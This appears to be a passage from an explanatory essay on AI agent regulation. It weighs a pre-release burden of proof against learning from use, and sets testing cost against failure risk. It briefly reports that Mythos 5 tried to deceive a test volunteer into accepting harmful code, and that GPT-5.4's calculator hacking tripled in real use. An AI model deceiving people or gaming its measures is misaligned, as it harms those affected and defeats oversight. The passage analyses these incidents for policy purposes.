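Because monitoring can fail and some harm is permanent, one could require the developer to show that an agent is safe before anyone releases it. Drug regulation works roughly this way. The developer knows most about the agent and can best afford to study it, while the people at risk may have no say. For example, the volunteer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive into accepting harmful code was not Anthropic's customer and gained nothing from the test.

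Taken literally, the rule would stop almost everything, because no finite number of tests can prove that a failure will never happen. A workable rule must specify how much safety the developer has to show, and for which harms.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people make things safer largely by using them, finding small errors and correcting them. He opposed requiring proof that something is harmless before anyone may try it, because people would then lose both its benefits and the knowledge that would have made the next version safer. OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. Its simulation of GPT-5.4 predicted that calculator hacking would become rarer, and only real use showed that it had tripled.

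A strict burden of proof could also make developers less honest. Noble and Storey observe that companies seeking approval for a mine or an oil platform avoid mentioning uncertainty, because officials might refuse permission. Noble and Storey would rather have officials approve some uncertain projects and require more monitoring in return.

The cost of delaying an agent's release can be compared with the harm the delay prevents. If an agent would save its users £50,000 a month, three more months of testing would cost them £150,000. If that testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10 to 5 per cent, it is worth doing when the failure would cost more than £3 million (£150,000 ÷ 0.05). A failure that costly is implausible for an agent that arranges meetings but easy to imagine for one that can move money or attack computer networks.

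Wildavsky's argument is strongest where errors are small, visible and reversible, and weakens as any of these conditions fails. The burden of proof can therefore differ from one of an agent's permissions to another. The purchasing company could let its agent place orders that suppliers will cancel free of charge within a day, and learn from the mistakes. But before the agent can send money to new bank accounts abroad, the company should require evidence that the payment limit holds, including evidence from someone who has tried to break it.
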